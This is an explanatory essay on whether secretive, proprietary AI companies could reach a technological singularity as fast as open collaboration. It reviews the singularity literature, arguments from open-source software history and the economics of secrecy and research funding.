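# Could closed, proprietary development reach a technological singularity?

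## What a singularity is, and what counts as closed development

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology improves itself so fast that unaided people can no longer follow or predict its progress. Current discussion centres on the point when artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over designing better AI systems. The companies closest to that point, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to their strongest models but keep most details of how they work secret.

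Academic researchers, by contrast, publish their findings so that others can check them and build on them. This difference has led to a dispute about how best to organise research. Some people think only open collaboration can move fast enough to reach a singularity. Others think private companies, with their money and their secrets, move at least as fast, and some expect open and closed work to advance side by side. Who is right depends a good deal on what "singularity", "closed" and "keep pace" mean, and people use all of these terms loosely.

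### Where the idea comes from

Stanislaw Ulam recalled that in the 1950s his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, spoke of accelerating technology that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary technical progress. The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of an ultraintelligent machine in 1965.

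In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. The date was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Good shows that each machine could improve on the last, but not how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. If each improvement is harder than the one before, progress could be slow.

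In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) moved the emphasis from the machine to the people watching it. He compared the change to the rise of humans among the animals. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, while people can try things out in their heads, thousands of times faster. A mind faster than human thought by a similar margin would bring a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) said he took the word from mathematics, where a singularity is a place at which some regularity breaks down, though nothing has to become infinite, and from physics, where what lies beyond a singularity is harder to know.

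The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued from the whole history of technology that each generation of tools helps to make the next, so the rate of progress grows. As a technology becomes cheaper and more effective, people also put more resources into it, which speeds progress further. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years. Counting each decade of a century at the rate it ends on gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years of progress at the starting rate, which matches his claim of some twenty thousand years of progress in the twenty-first century. He granted that particular methods reach their limits, and expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and some new method to take over, as had happened several times before.

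Kurzweil's singularity is a period of time. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that growth rates stay finite throughout this period and that the curve looks vertical only to people whose brains have not changed. He also disagreed with those who think nothing useful can be said about what follows.

These accounts share a feedback loop, an acceleration that comes from it, and a stage at which ordinary human understanding falls behind. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, wrote that the three accounts support one another in their modest versions but clash in their strong ones. He argued that anyone who extends a smooth curve of computing power to 2099 is making predictions that Vinge's view rules out and ignoring the jump in speed that Good's view implies. Yudkowsky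 also added a condition that Good had left out, that the loop runs away only if each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

Whether a closed company could reach a singularity depends partly on where the loop runs. Good's loop could run inside one building, given a capable enough machine and the computers to run it, but Kurzweil's runs through an entire civilisation, including chip factories and biology, which no single company owns. Vinge allowed for both. In 1993 he rated the Internet, used as a "combination human/machine tool", as the fastest-moving of the projects he listed, and the Internet is very unlike a sealed laboratory. So a closed company might set off an intelligence explosion alone, while the broader acceleration that Kurzweil describes needs many organisations, whether or not they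 keep their work secret.

### Whether one will happen

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, has 22 authors from universities, institutes and AI companies. Their definition sets a lower bar than Good's because it doesn't require a machine that beats every human at everything. They name four frictions that could hold back the acceleration: diminishing returns as the easy discoveries run out, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and work such as long training runs that takes months regardless of the researcher's ability. They judge that a path to an explosion is consistent with the evidence so far, but that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level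 needed to start one.

Experts disagree about this. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. They had invited 182 people, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is. Company staff may know more than academics, or may simply have more faith in their employers' project.

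In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith summed up the arguments of that autumn. The technologist Ramez Naam saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found an acceleration inside Anthropic and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. METR relied on company data that are not public, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. Secrecy makes progress towards a singularity harder to see, whether or not it also slows that progress.

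Some people say the singularity has already begun. On 22 November 2026 Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed readers to the singularity, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). He was replying to a post about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, which an Anthropic researcher said he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the proof as unverified. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that AI still cannot drive a car in all conditions. Neither point settles whether a singularity has begun, because all the definitions above depend on whether AI systems are helping to improve technology faster, and by how much.

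### Openness is several choices

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". A developer can be open in some respects and closed in others, because it decides separately whether to share source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, information about what its systems can do, and its own goals. Bostrom noted that a laboratory that published all of these could be more open still, for example by putting webcams in its meeting rooms. When he uses "openness" without qualification, he means releasing all relevant code as promptly as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas.

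*Clopen AI*, by the computer scientist Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), separates technical information (papers, data, code) from strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on the ethics board). A company can tell the public a great deal about its plans without revealing anything that would help a rival build anything. Krakovna also pointed out that a paper alone is often not enough for others to reproduce a result, because it leaves out important settings.

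Bostrom's list does not include trained weights, which have since become central to the argument. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, study it and train it further. The developer of an open-weight model lets people download its weights. An open-source model, in the programmers' sense, would also come with the training code and at least a full account of the data, so that others could understand and rebuild it. Researchers who have only the weights can build on the model, but they do not learn which of the developer's experiments failed.

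Claude is a closed product. Anyone can pay to use it, but Anthropic does not release its weights, training data or training code. Anthropic publishes research papers and is fairly forthcoming about capabilities. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single-digit percentages in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is an open-weight model. DeepSeek put the weights online under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, and described the training method in a paper. It did not release the training data, so R1 is not open source.

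A company can also choose not to sell access to its best model and keep it for its own researchers. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected AI companies to do this with models capable of AI research. One reason they gave was that selling access allows distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model and so gains some of that model's abilities.

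Proprietary technology need not be secret. A patent gives an inventor a temporary exclusive right in exchange for a published description full enough for a skilled reader to reproduce the invention. Rivals may not use the method without permission, but they can learn from the description and look for a way around the patent, which they can't do when the method is kept as a trade secret. Bostrom observes that a company can forgo secrecy, which pleases researchers who want to publish, and still keep its patents. Secrecy affects the speed of research more than ownership does. Closed development therefore means keeping code, models, data and findings inside the organisation that made them, whatever legal rights cover them. Open development means publishing code and findings promptly for anyone to use and change. Real companies fall somewhere between the two, and may be more open with some of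 these things than with others.

### Why sharing knowledge does not use it up

All of this matters more because knowledge does not behave like other goods. A computer chip is a rival good, in economists' terms, because it cannot run an experiment while it serves a paying customer. Ten of the people Field and colleagues interviewed raised this trade-off. A training method is non-rival, since a thousand laboratories can use it at once without leaving the laboratory that found it with any less of it.

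Keeping a method secret therefore causes a loss that locking up a warehouse of chips does not. Other laboratories that could have used the method go without it or spend months rediscovering it, and nobody gets any extra use of it in exchange. The owner gains an advantage over its competitors and a chance to earn back what the research cost. Both sides of the dispute accept this, but advocates of openness point to the use that secrecy wastes, while defenders of closed development point out that a company has less reason to pay for ideas that it cannot keep others from using.

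Although ideas are non-rival, Bostrom notes that copying one takes time and effort, so even an inventor who publishes everything about an idea has it to himself for a while.

### What "keep pace" can mean

The claim that closed development can keep pace may mean only that it eventually reaches a singularity. This is the weakest version of the claim, since it sets no deadline and fails only if secrecy makes progress stall for good. That could happen if the next step costs more than any single company can pay or takes more ideas than it can produce. Vinge described roughly this kind of stall, in which hardware improves until the design work becomes too complex to automate and then levels off, but he did not blame secrecy for it.

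A stronger claim is that closed development would reach a singularity as soon as open development would. Small differences add up, because each advance speeds up later ones. In Kurzweil's account, the rate of progress doubles every ten years. If secrecy stretched that to fifteen, closed development would still get there, but ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would take 150 years instead of 100.

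Or the speaker may mean that a closed company stays ahead of its open rivals. A company can do this even if secrecy slows everyone down. Suppose every well-funded laboratory is closed and only a few volunteers publish. The best closed laboratory leads the volunteers every year and reaches a singularity in 2060. If all the laboratories had shared their findings, they would have reached it in 2040. A small lead doesn't imply slow progress either. Open projects may trail by only a few months because they copy a closed leader that is moving very fast. The measured gap between open and closed models is therefore evidence about the lead, but it cannot show when either side would have reached a singularity under different rules.

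### One closed company, or a closed field

A company that publishes nothing can still learn from what others publish. When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, and staff who changed jobs took ideas with them. A secretive company in such a field gets nearly all the benefit of openness without contributing to it. If every company stops publishing, each has to find out for itself what the others already know.

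Bostrom distinguishes between a general rule that pushes all developers to be more open and one laboratory's own decision to be more open, and he reaches different conclusions about how they affect the speed of development. A rule changes what everyone can earn from research and so may change how much research they pay for. He largely sets that effect aside when he considers one laboratory's decision. The same distinction matters for closure. One closed company's success in a field where others publish is weak evidence that a field of closed companies would do well, because that success may depend on other people's papers.

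The strongest American models today are closed, but companies such as DeepSeek release weights and describe their methods, and universities still publish. Even if Anthropic or OpenAI got ahead of every open project in these conditions, we wouldn't know whether ten such companies would have got as far if each had been cut off from the others and from published science.

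## The case that only open collaboration is fast enough

People who think a singularity needs open collaboration argue that if progress comes from using technology to improve technology, it should be fastest where the most people are free to improve it. Philip Dorrell (2005) developed this argument for software in *The Open Source Singularity*, an essay on his blog.

Dorrell begins with the kind of self-improvement loop that Good and Kurzweil described, and expects it to run until the technology is as good as it can be. He thinks the best short-term opportunity for self-improvement is for people and computers to work together to change software, including the software that programmers use to write more software.

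He then compares two kinds of software. The owner of a proprietary program decides who may use, distribute and change it, while anyone may do all three with an open-source program, subject at most to some licence conditions. Anyone can also merge two open-source programs into a third, but merging two proprietary programs requires one company to own both or the owners to negotiate a deal. He concludes that an open loop is more likely to take off first, because open-source software has the fewest limits on who can change it and how. A proprietary singularity would very likely have to happen inside one company.

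Dorrell conceded that copyright lets the owner of a program charge for it, so companies can put more resources into development than open-source projects can, and that for many purposes the best program available was proprietary. He still suspected that freedom to modify would matter more in the long run, though he said he could not be sure. He thought companies hold back development because they need a coherent and reliable range of products, which limits what even their own staff may change, and because they build restrictions into what they sell. He also expected better programming tools to reduce the resources needed for each improvement, making a company's larger budget less and less important.

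This last step is the weakest, because better tools make the work cheaper for the company too. Suppose a company can pay for a thousand improvements a year and an open project for a hundred. If new tools make each improvement ten times cheaper, the company can make ten thousand and the project a thousand, so the company still makes ten times as many. Its advantage shrinks only if useful improvements start to run out, or if the new tools bring in many more volunteers. The second is quite possible, since more people will help when they can do something useful in an evening.

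The two sides don't exchange their work on equal terms either. Dorrell noted that companies can use open-source programs to build proprietary ones, and that search-engine companies may run open-source code on their own computers. Outsiders can use these products but can't build on the companies' code.

### Whether more people means faster progress

Dorrell's argument also holds only if adding people speeds up a project. But the software engineer Fred Brooks had famously observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Programmers have to coordinate, and a group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. Ten people form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950, which is 110 times as many.

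In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), the programmer Eric Raymond tried to explain why the problem Brooks described had not ruined Linux, an operating system that several thousand part-time programmers around the world had written over the Internet. He argued that Brooks assumed everyone talks to everyone. An open-source project typically has a core of one to three developers and many more people who test the program and send in corrections. These people deal with the core and rarely with one another, so adding a hundred of them does not create thousands of new conversations.

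Users who can read a program's source code are also better at finding faults than users of a closed program. They can point to the line that fails, while other users can report only that the program crashed. Because they use the program in different ways and know different things, a fault that baffles one of them is often obvious to another. Raymond summed this up as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

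He tested the idea by running fetchmail, a program for collecting email, the way Linus Torvalds ran Linux, with frequent releases and users as fellow developers. By 2000 about 800 people had contributed. He concluded that closed companies could not win against communities able to put orders of magnitude more skilled time into a problem. But fetchmail was one small program, and it had no closed version to compare it with.

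Raymond himself wrote that volunteers can test, debug and improve a program this way, but that it would be very hard for them to start one. Torvalds took his design from Unix, an older operating system, and Raymond began with someone else's mail program. Publishing code also does not guarantee that helpers will come. In 1998 Netscape announced, partly under Raymond's influence, that it would give away the source code of its web browser. For more than a year, outsiders needed a licence for another company's library before they could build the program. Far fewer of them joined than the founders had hoped, and the project took two and a half years to build a production-quality browser.

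Some AI research resembles debugging. Thousands of people can try variations on a published model and quickly see whether each change raises its score. Training a new frontier model is more like starting a project, which Raymond thought open collaboration couldn't do, and it also takes enormous computing power. Raymond could leave computers out of his argument because, in his experience, open-source projects failed when developers lost interest, and essentially never for lack of machines.

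### Whether secrecy has already delayed a singularity

In *H+ Conference and the Singularity Faster* (2010), a post on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, the former Microsoft programmer Keith Curtis asked whether 1,000 people split into groups of five, each writing its own encyclopedia, could produce one as good as all 1,000 could write together. He argued that AI researchers were working like these small groups. Computer vision, the attempt to make computers recognise what is in an image, had more than enough people with doctorates, he wrote, but they had spread their work over 200 or more codebases "plus countless proprietary ones", and none had enough contributors to become the standard. He also blamed the programming languages C and C++, which he thought made code hard to share, and urged scientists to move to Python.

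In his *Open Letter to Ray Kurzweil*, later that year, Curtis told Kurzweil that his dates for the singularity were far too late. He wrote that all the benefits of the singularity could have come years earlier if people had started efforts like Wikipedia in 1991 instead of 2001. He did not think anyone had needed to wait for better hardware. He agreed with John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who had said in 2004 that the computers of thirty years before were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Kurzweil replied that open and proprietary software would coexist.

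The 1991 date is hard to defend even on the open-source side. Raymond considered cheap Internet access necessary for the way Linux developed, and he dated the takeoff of Internet service providers to 1993 and 1994.

Curtis quoted Torvalds to explain why secrecy did so much harm. Torvalds said that science may take a few hundred years to work something out, but it gets there because people can build on one another's knowledge. Witches and alchemists may be just as clever, but they hide what they know or pass it to an apprentice, so their knowledge never accumulates and can never become better than what a single person or company can understand. Torvalds thought proprietary software has the same limit, because it eventually becomes too complicated for even a large company to understand, and the company's politics and goals restrict it further.

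Torvalds used the comparison more than once. *Science vs. witchcraft*, by the journalist Dylan Tweney, quotes a BusinessWeek interview in which Torvalds said that witchcraft "just died out". In Charles Babcock's *The Torvalds Transcript* (2007), he added a selfish reason for sharing, that contributors get more work back from others than they have to put in.

The comparison to alchemy fits a lone inventor better than a large company. An alchemist's knowledge could die with him, but a company's researchers can read one another's results, keep records that outlast them, and read whatever outsiders publish. Torvalds gives a reason to think there is a limit to what one company can do, but no way to tell how high it is, so a company might reach a singularity before hitting it.

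Curtis's encyclopedia is also a doubtful model for AI. In a comment under the open letter, a reader called Miley pointed out that Wikipedia pools resources, while AI researchers are trying to create something with very little precedent. A thousand volunteers can each write about a different subject they already know, but they may be no help when nobody knows what to write. Curtis answered that people had known for decades roughly what a neural network should look like. (A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large number of weights.) He thought they lacked a place to work out the details together.

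Another reader, Jordan Lederer, asked under the earlier post whether it was better for everybody to go down one dead end than to explore a hundred routes, and mentioned Japan's national AI project, which had relied on the programming language Prolog and achieved little. Curtis replied that Python doesn't stop anyone from exploring any area of science. That is a fair defence of a shared language, but a shared vision program would also contain decisions about method, which are hard to undo once hundreds of people depend on them.

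Torvalds had worried about the same thing. A comment on Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds about SCO, IP, MS and Transmeta* quotes him as saying that it is "a very bad thing" to concentrate on one line of development without knowing the end point. He was defending open source, in which anyone who disagrees with the main project can copy the code and take it in another direction. But each copy divides the contributors again, which Curtis wanted to stop.

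His own figures show that open work can be just as scattered. Curtis counted the proprietary vision programs separately, so most of the 200 or more codebases were presumably not proprietary, yet their authors had still not collaborated. Another reader, Chris Johnson, complained in a comment on the open letter that more than fifty early-stage projects in almost every category of software never got any further. Shared research code may also be useless to others. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large replication analysis in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the workflows reproduced their original results. Ending secrecy would have removed only part of the waste that Curtis described.

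### What happened in computer vision

Computer vision made rapid progress soon after Curtis wrote, so his claims about it can be checked. From 2010 researchers held a yearly contest based on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Entrants trained their programs on the same 1.2 million or so images in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored them on a separate set of images. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network. Given five guesses per image, it failed to name the right category for about 15% of the images, compared with about 26% for the next-best team. Within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

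Curtis was right that the central idea was already available, since researchers had built networks of this type in the 1980s. He was also right about sharing. The Toronto team needed a public collection of images far larger than three people could have labelled, and Krizhevsky published his code for others to build on. Researchers later settled on a few open frameworks, libraries of ready-made parts for building and training networks. The best known are TensorFlow, from Google, and PyTorch, from Facebook. People mostly use them from Python, as Curtis had hoped.

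McCarthy was wrong about hardware. The Toronto team trained its network for five to six days on two graphics cards, a model first sold in November 2010, five months after his post. Together the cards could do at most about 3 trillion calculations a second. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of 1976, could do about 160 million, so the same job would have taken it nearly 300 years. McCarthy could have answered that a better program would need far fewer calculations, but nobody has yet shown one that could learn this task on a 1970s computer. Both the cards and the Nvidia software for programming them were proprietary.

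Three people wrote the winning program, not a hundred scientists working on one codebase, and they were competing with teams that used other methods. Most leading vision programs of 2010 relied on features that experts had designed by hand. A single official codebase started that year would probably have done the same, which might have delayed the success of neural networks.

The statistician David Donoho gives a better account of what helped in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), which distinguishes shared data, shared code that others can rerun, and challenges in which researchers compete on the same task. Donoho argues that when a field has all three, it enters a new era in which people can reproduce and extend one another's work with almost no friction. He also describes contests with public data in which most entrants do not share their code. The ImageNet contest was close to this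 type, because entrants did not have to publish their code. According to *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, Donoho regards machine learning as the field that has gone furthest towards frictionless sharing.

The history of computer vision is stronger evidence for the value of open data and a common test than for the value of one common codebase. Sharing and faster chips came to the field at about the same time, so it is much harder to tell how much each contributed to the acceleration.

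### The case since large language models

Later advocates had to apply the argument to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which cost far more to build than an email program. In May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked Google memo under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023). In business, a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. Fortune (2023) named the author as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer.

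Two months earlier, somebody had leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model made by Meta. Within weeks outsiders had it running on a laptop and had taught it to follow instructions. Sernau credited much of this to a technique called low-rank adaptation, in which the user trains a set of changes that can be thousands of times smaller than a full update of the model's weights. For the most popular model sizes this cost about $100 and took less than a day. Dorrell had expected the cost of an improvement to fall in this way. People could also publish their changes and combine them with other people's, so the improvements built up, whereas a company that trains a giant model from scratch throws away the improvements to the old one. Sernau concluded that many quick improvements to small models would overtake slow improvements to large ones.

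But the volunteers had not paid for the most expensive step. Most were improving a model that Meta had trained, and the makers of Vicuna, one well-known version, also trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Some of the evidence that open models had nearly caught up came from asking people which of two chatbots they preferred, which is a poor test of whether a model could do research. Dylan Patel and Afzal Ahmad, who published the memo, added that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. Sernau expected open models to overtake OpenAI's eventually unless the company changed its stance, but more than three years later, the strongest models are still closed.

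Jim Zemlin (2025) revived the argument in *We Have No Moat* after the release of DeepSeek-R1. Zemlin heads the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. He claimed that the head start of closed companies had shrunk to 24 hours, because Hugging Face had released an open version of OpenAI's research tool Deep Research a day after the original. He admitted that the copy was "not yet comparable". OpenAI, a closed company, had still released the tool first.

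David Siegel (2026), in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, relies less on such races than on a comparison with software. Siegel, a co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s in the office next to that of Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement. He told Stallman that software would advance only if companies kept control of their code, but after about two years Stallman persuaded him that software is a body of knowledge, which grows stronger when people share it. Siegel now says the same of AI. He argues that companies are closing the field just when shared knowledge would do the most good, because AI's methods are far from settled and the deepest breakthroughs may still be ahead. He also argues that they are making it harder to train new researchers, who cannot learn from systems they cannot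 see.

Open-weight models do not satisfy him, because they don't show other people how to build a better one. Developers can also stop releasing them whenever they like.

The point about timing is plausible, because an earlier finding can speed up more of the research that follows. But Siegel argues mainly from the success of Linux and other open-source software, which volunteers could write on ordinary computers. He accepts that frontier models keep getting more expensive and that the race to build them "may well stay with the giants", but says open AI can be useful without matching their scale. That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to give everyone a good open alternative, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that only open collaboration can reach a singularity, since an intelligence explosion would most likely begin with the most capable systems. Siegel wants governments,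 companies and charities to pay for the computing power that open research needs. Dorrell had hoped that resources would matter less as the tools improved, but they have come to matter more at the frontier of AI.

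## The case that closed development is fast enough, or faster

Defenders of closed development can accept that secrecy wastes knowledge and still expect closed companies to reach a singularity first. Their main argument is that a company earns more from a finding it keeps to itself, and that the profit pays for research that might not otherwise happen.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that an economy that always makes the best use of its resources may still fall behind one that never does, because some waste may be necessary for faster growth. He compared long-term investment in a time of rapid change to shooting at a target that moves jerkily, and argued that companies need some protection before they will invest, such as patents or "temporary secrecy of processes". Someone looking at a single moment sees a company withholding something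 useful, but misses the growth that this protects.

Schumpeter found that the hours of work needed to buy the things workers bought had fallen quickly since 1899, and that large companies were usually responsible where progress was most obvious. This is better evidence that size speeds progress than that secrecy does, because a large company can also afford better machines.

Kenneth Arrow stated the conflict more exactly in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Once somebody has made a discovery, society gains most if everyone can use it for no more than the cost of passing it on. But giving it away "provides no incentive for investment in research". Inventors who can charge for a discovery, or keep others from using it, have a reason to invest, but then fewer people use it.

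Arrow also explained why inventors often keep a discovery instead of selling it. A buyer can't judge what information is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has it for nothing and can copy it for others. Without legal protection, the owner can keep a monopoly only by using the discovery himself, even if someone else could use it better. An AI company with a better training method likewise can hardly explain the method to a rival and then ask for payment, but it can use the method to train a model and sell access to that model.

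Arrow still thought that private companies probably invest too little in research. Large corporations could bear the risk best, he thought, because they run many projects and can absorb some failures. But inventors rarely collect the full value of a discovery, because using it reveals at least part of it and employees take what they know to their next job. In an ideal socialist economy, he wrote, the inventor's reward would not depend on what users pay. A government or charity that pays for open research separates the two in a similar way.

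Suppose a training method costs $100 million to develop, and a company could earn $150 million from it by keeping it secret but only $60 million by publishing it at once. If companies have to publish, nobody will develop the method unless a government or charity pays, so allowing secrecy can produce a method that would not otherwise exist. Now suppose the company would earn $120 million even after publishing. It would develop the method either way, and secrecy would add $30 million to its profit while other laboratories went without the method. Secrecy would then speed up research only if the company spent the extra money on research that produced more progress than the other laboratories lost.

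### How much money closed companies have

If recent reports are right, annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic roughly tripled within months in 2026. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a forum post that grades some AI forecasts from 2024, gave about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic, based on reports from that spring. In August, Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. The Reuters and Axios figures are unaudited and project recent income over a full year, so neither company had necessarily received that much in the previous twelve months.

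Computing costs even more. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. That figure includes spending on things other than AI. The four companies have large older businesses in advertising, shopping and software, so much of the money does not come from keeping AI research secret.

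These figures show that companies can pay for frontier research on a scale that volunteers cannot. They are weaker evidence that secrecy makes this possible. Customers pay for a model that works well and runs reliably on someone else's computers, and many would keep paying if the company published its methods, though it is much harder to say how many would leave for a cheaper copy.

### What companies would still earn if they published

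Bostrom accepts that a rule against secrecy could reduce spending on research, but lists several rewards that would remain. A company that does original research builds the skill it needs to understand and use other people's. It also gets a head start, because copying takes time, and it may profit from being the first to know that a technology works.

A company may also own something that becomes more valuable when the idea spreads. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach previously unreachable ore. Its deposits become more valuable even if other mines copy the technique. A software firm can likewise give its program away and charge for advice and support.

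For an AI company, the equivalent of the ore is its stock of computers. Bostrom notes that if all developers had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in computing power and data. A company with a million chips would therefore gain more from a published method than a company with a thousand. But rivals with a million chips each would gain as much as the inventor, and competition would pass much of the benefit on to customers. So this reward for publishing is larger for a single giant than for each of five companies of equal size.

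Reputation is another reason to publish. Researchers want colleagues and future employers to see what they can do, and Bostrom thinks this matters most to the best young researchers. A company that lets its researchers publish can hire better people.

Ilya Sutskever gave the same reason in a 2016 email, soon after he helped found OpenAI (quoted in Willison, 2024). He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term because it helped with recruitment, but that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science".

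Sutskever wanted to close the research for safety, not speed. He feared that AI might suddenly become far more capable, and that open code would then help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build an unsafe version. But he assumed that OpenAI could finish building AI after it stopped sharing its research. By then, openness would have helped it hire its staff, and it would have learned from years of other people's published work.

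Bostrom doubts that anyone can say in general whether a rule in favour of openness would speed up research. Under such a rule, companies might spend less, but they would also waste less on duplicated work and patent negotiations. He also cites a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which even voluntary openness can slow growth. Under some assumptions, a philanthropist who gives innovations away discourages too much private research. Free open-weight models could do this to AI companies by taking their customers. But spending plans rose by 77% in a year when anyone could download good models for free, so any such effect has not been strong enough to stop the boom.

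### Why full secrecy favours large companies

Groups with more money can hire more researchers, and Bostrom argues that under full secrecy a group's chance of winning the race grows faster than its size. Each group has to make every necessary discovery itself, so a small group is likely to miss at least one. Under full openness, groups share their discoveries and the winner is whichever group makes the last one, so a group's chance is roughly proportional to its size.

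He illustrates this with a model he calls too simple to be realistic. Suppose that building an AI takes k key ideas, and that each researcher finds any particular idea at a rate of r per year. Over y years, a lone researcher has a probability p = 1 − e^(−ry) of finding a given idea, and p^k of finding all of them. For a group of n researchers who share everything with one another, the probabilities are q = 1 − e^(−rny) and q^k. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to find all the ideas, and this ratio grows with the number of ideas needed.

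Suppose a breakthrough requires three ideas, and each researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one in a given period. A researcher working alone has a 0.1% chance of finding all three. A group of five has a 41% chance of finding each idea and a 6.9% chance of finding all three, so it is almost seventy times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If two of the ideas are already public, the lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding the third and the group has a 41% chance, so the group is only about four times as likely to succeed.

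This explains why a large company might prefer a closed race, but a company's chance of winning is different from the speed of the whole field. The same model can also compare closed companies with a single group that shares everything:

| Researchers | How they work | Chance that one group has all three ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One group that shares everything | 28% |
| 10 | Two closed companies of five | 13% |
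| 16 | Two closed companies of eight | 34% |

With the same ten people, secrecy cuts the chance of success by more than half, because each company has to find all three ideas for itself. But if secrecy earns enough to employ sixteen people instead of ten, the closed field does better than the open one. Whether the extra money makes up for the duplicated work therefore depends on how much more research it pays for. In this example, the closed companies need roughly 45% more researchers to break even. With more companies or more ideas to find, they would need a larger increase.

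The model also leaves out the work of coordinating people, which Brooks described. Ten people in one company can share everything much more easily than ten people in ten organisations, which favours closed development. The model leaves out hardware too. Bostrom thinks that if hardware were already plentiful and only one idea were missing, openness would give a small group a better chance of starting an intelligence explosion.

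### The forecast that closed companies would pull away

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that secrecy would soon create large gaps between developers. In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he wrote that open projects had kept up until then because companies had published their best methods, so everyone used much the same ones. He argued that the important ideas were now becoming secret, so open-source developers would have "a much harder time competing", and even a leading company could get stuck while another raced ahead.

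He expected this to matter soon because companies were running out of text. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). One large public copy of the web holds about 30 trillion tokens after simple duplicates are removed, and training on the same text repeatedly soon stops helping. Companies would therefore need methods that let a model learn more from the same amount of text, for example by trying problems, failing and trying again. They were already working on such methods without publishing the results.

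In another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner estimated that the secrets of a few American companies could become as valuable as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He based this on his estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 a year, which compounds to 10 over two years and 100 over four. A rival who knew none of these improvements would need that much more hardware to keep up.

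Aschenbrenner thought companies could keep these secrets if they tried, because perhaps only dozens of people needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. Some trading firms keep their methods secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. But he thought AI companies were guarding their secrets very badly, and his forecast depended on their doing better. RAND, a research institute, considers such knowledge far harder to contain than model weights, because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

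Secrecy can also slow the leader down. Aschenbrenner accepted that strict security might slow a company's research, and used a loss of 10% as his example. He argued that a country would still do better to advance at 90% of full speed and keep its lead than to let others steal everything. That is a reasonable argument for someone who mainly wants to stay ahead of China.

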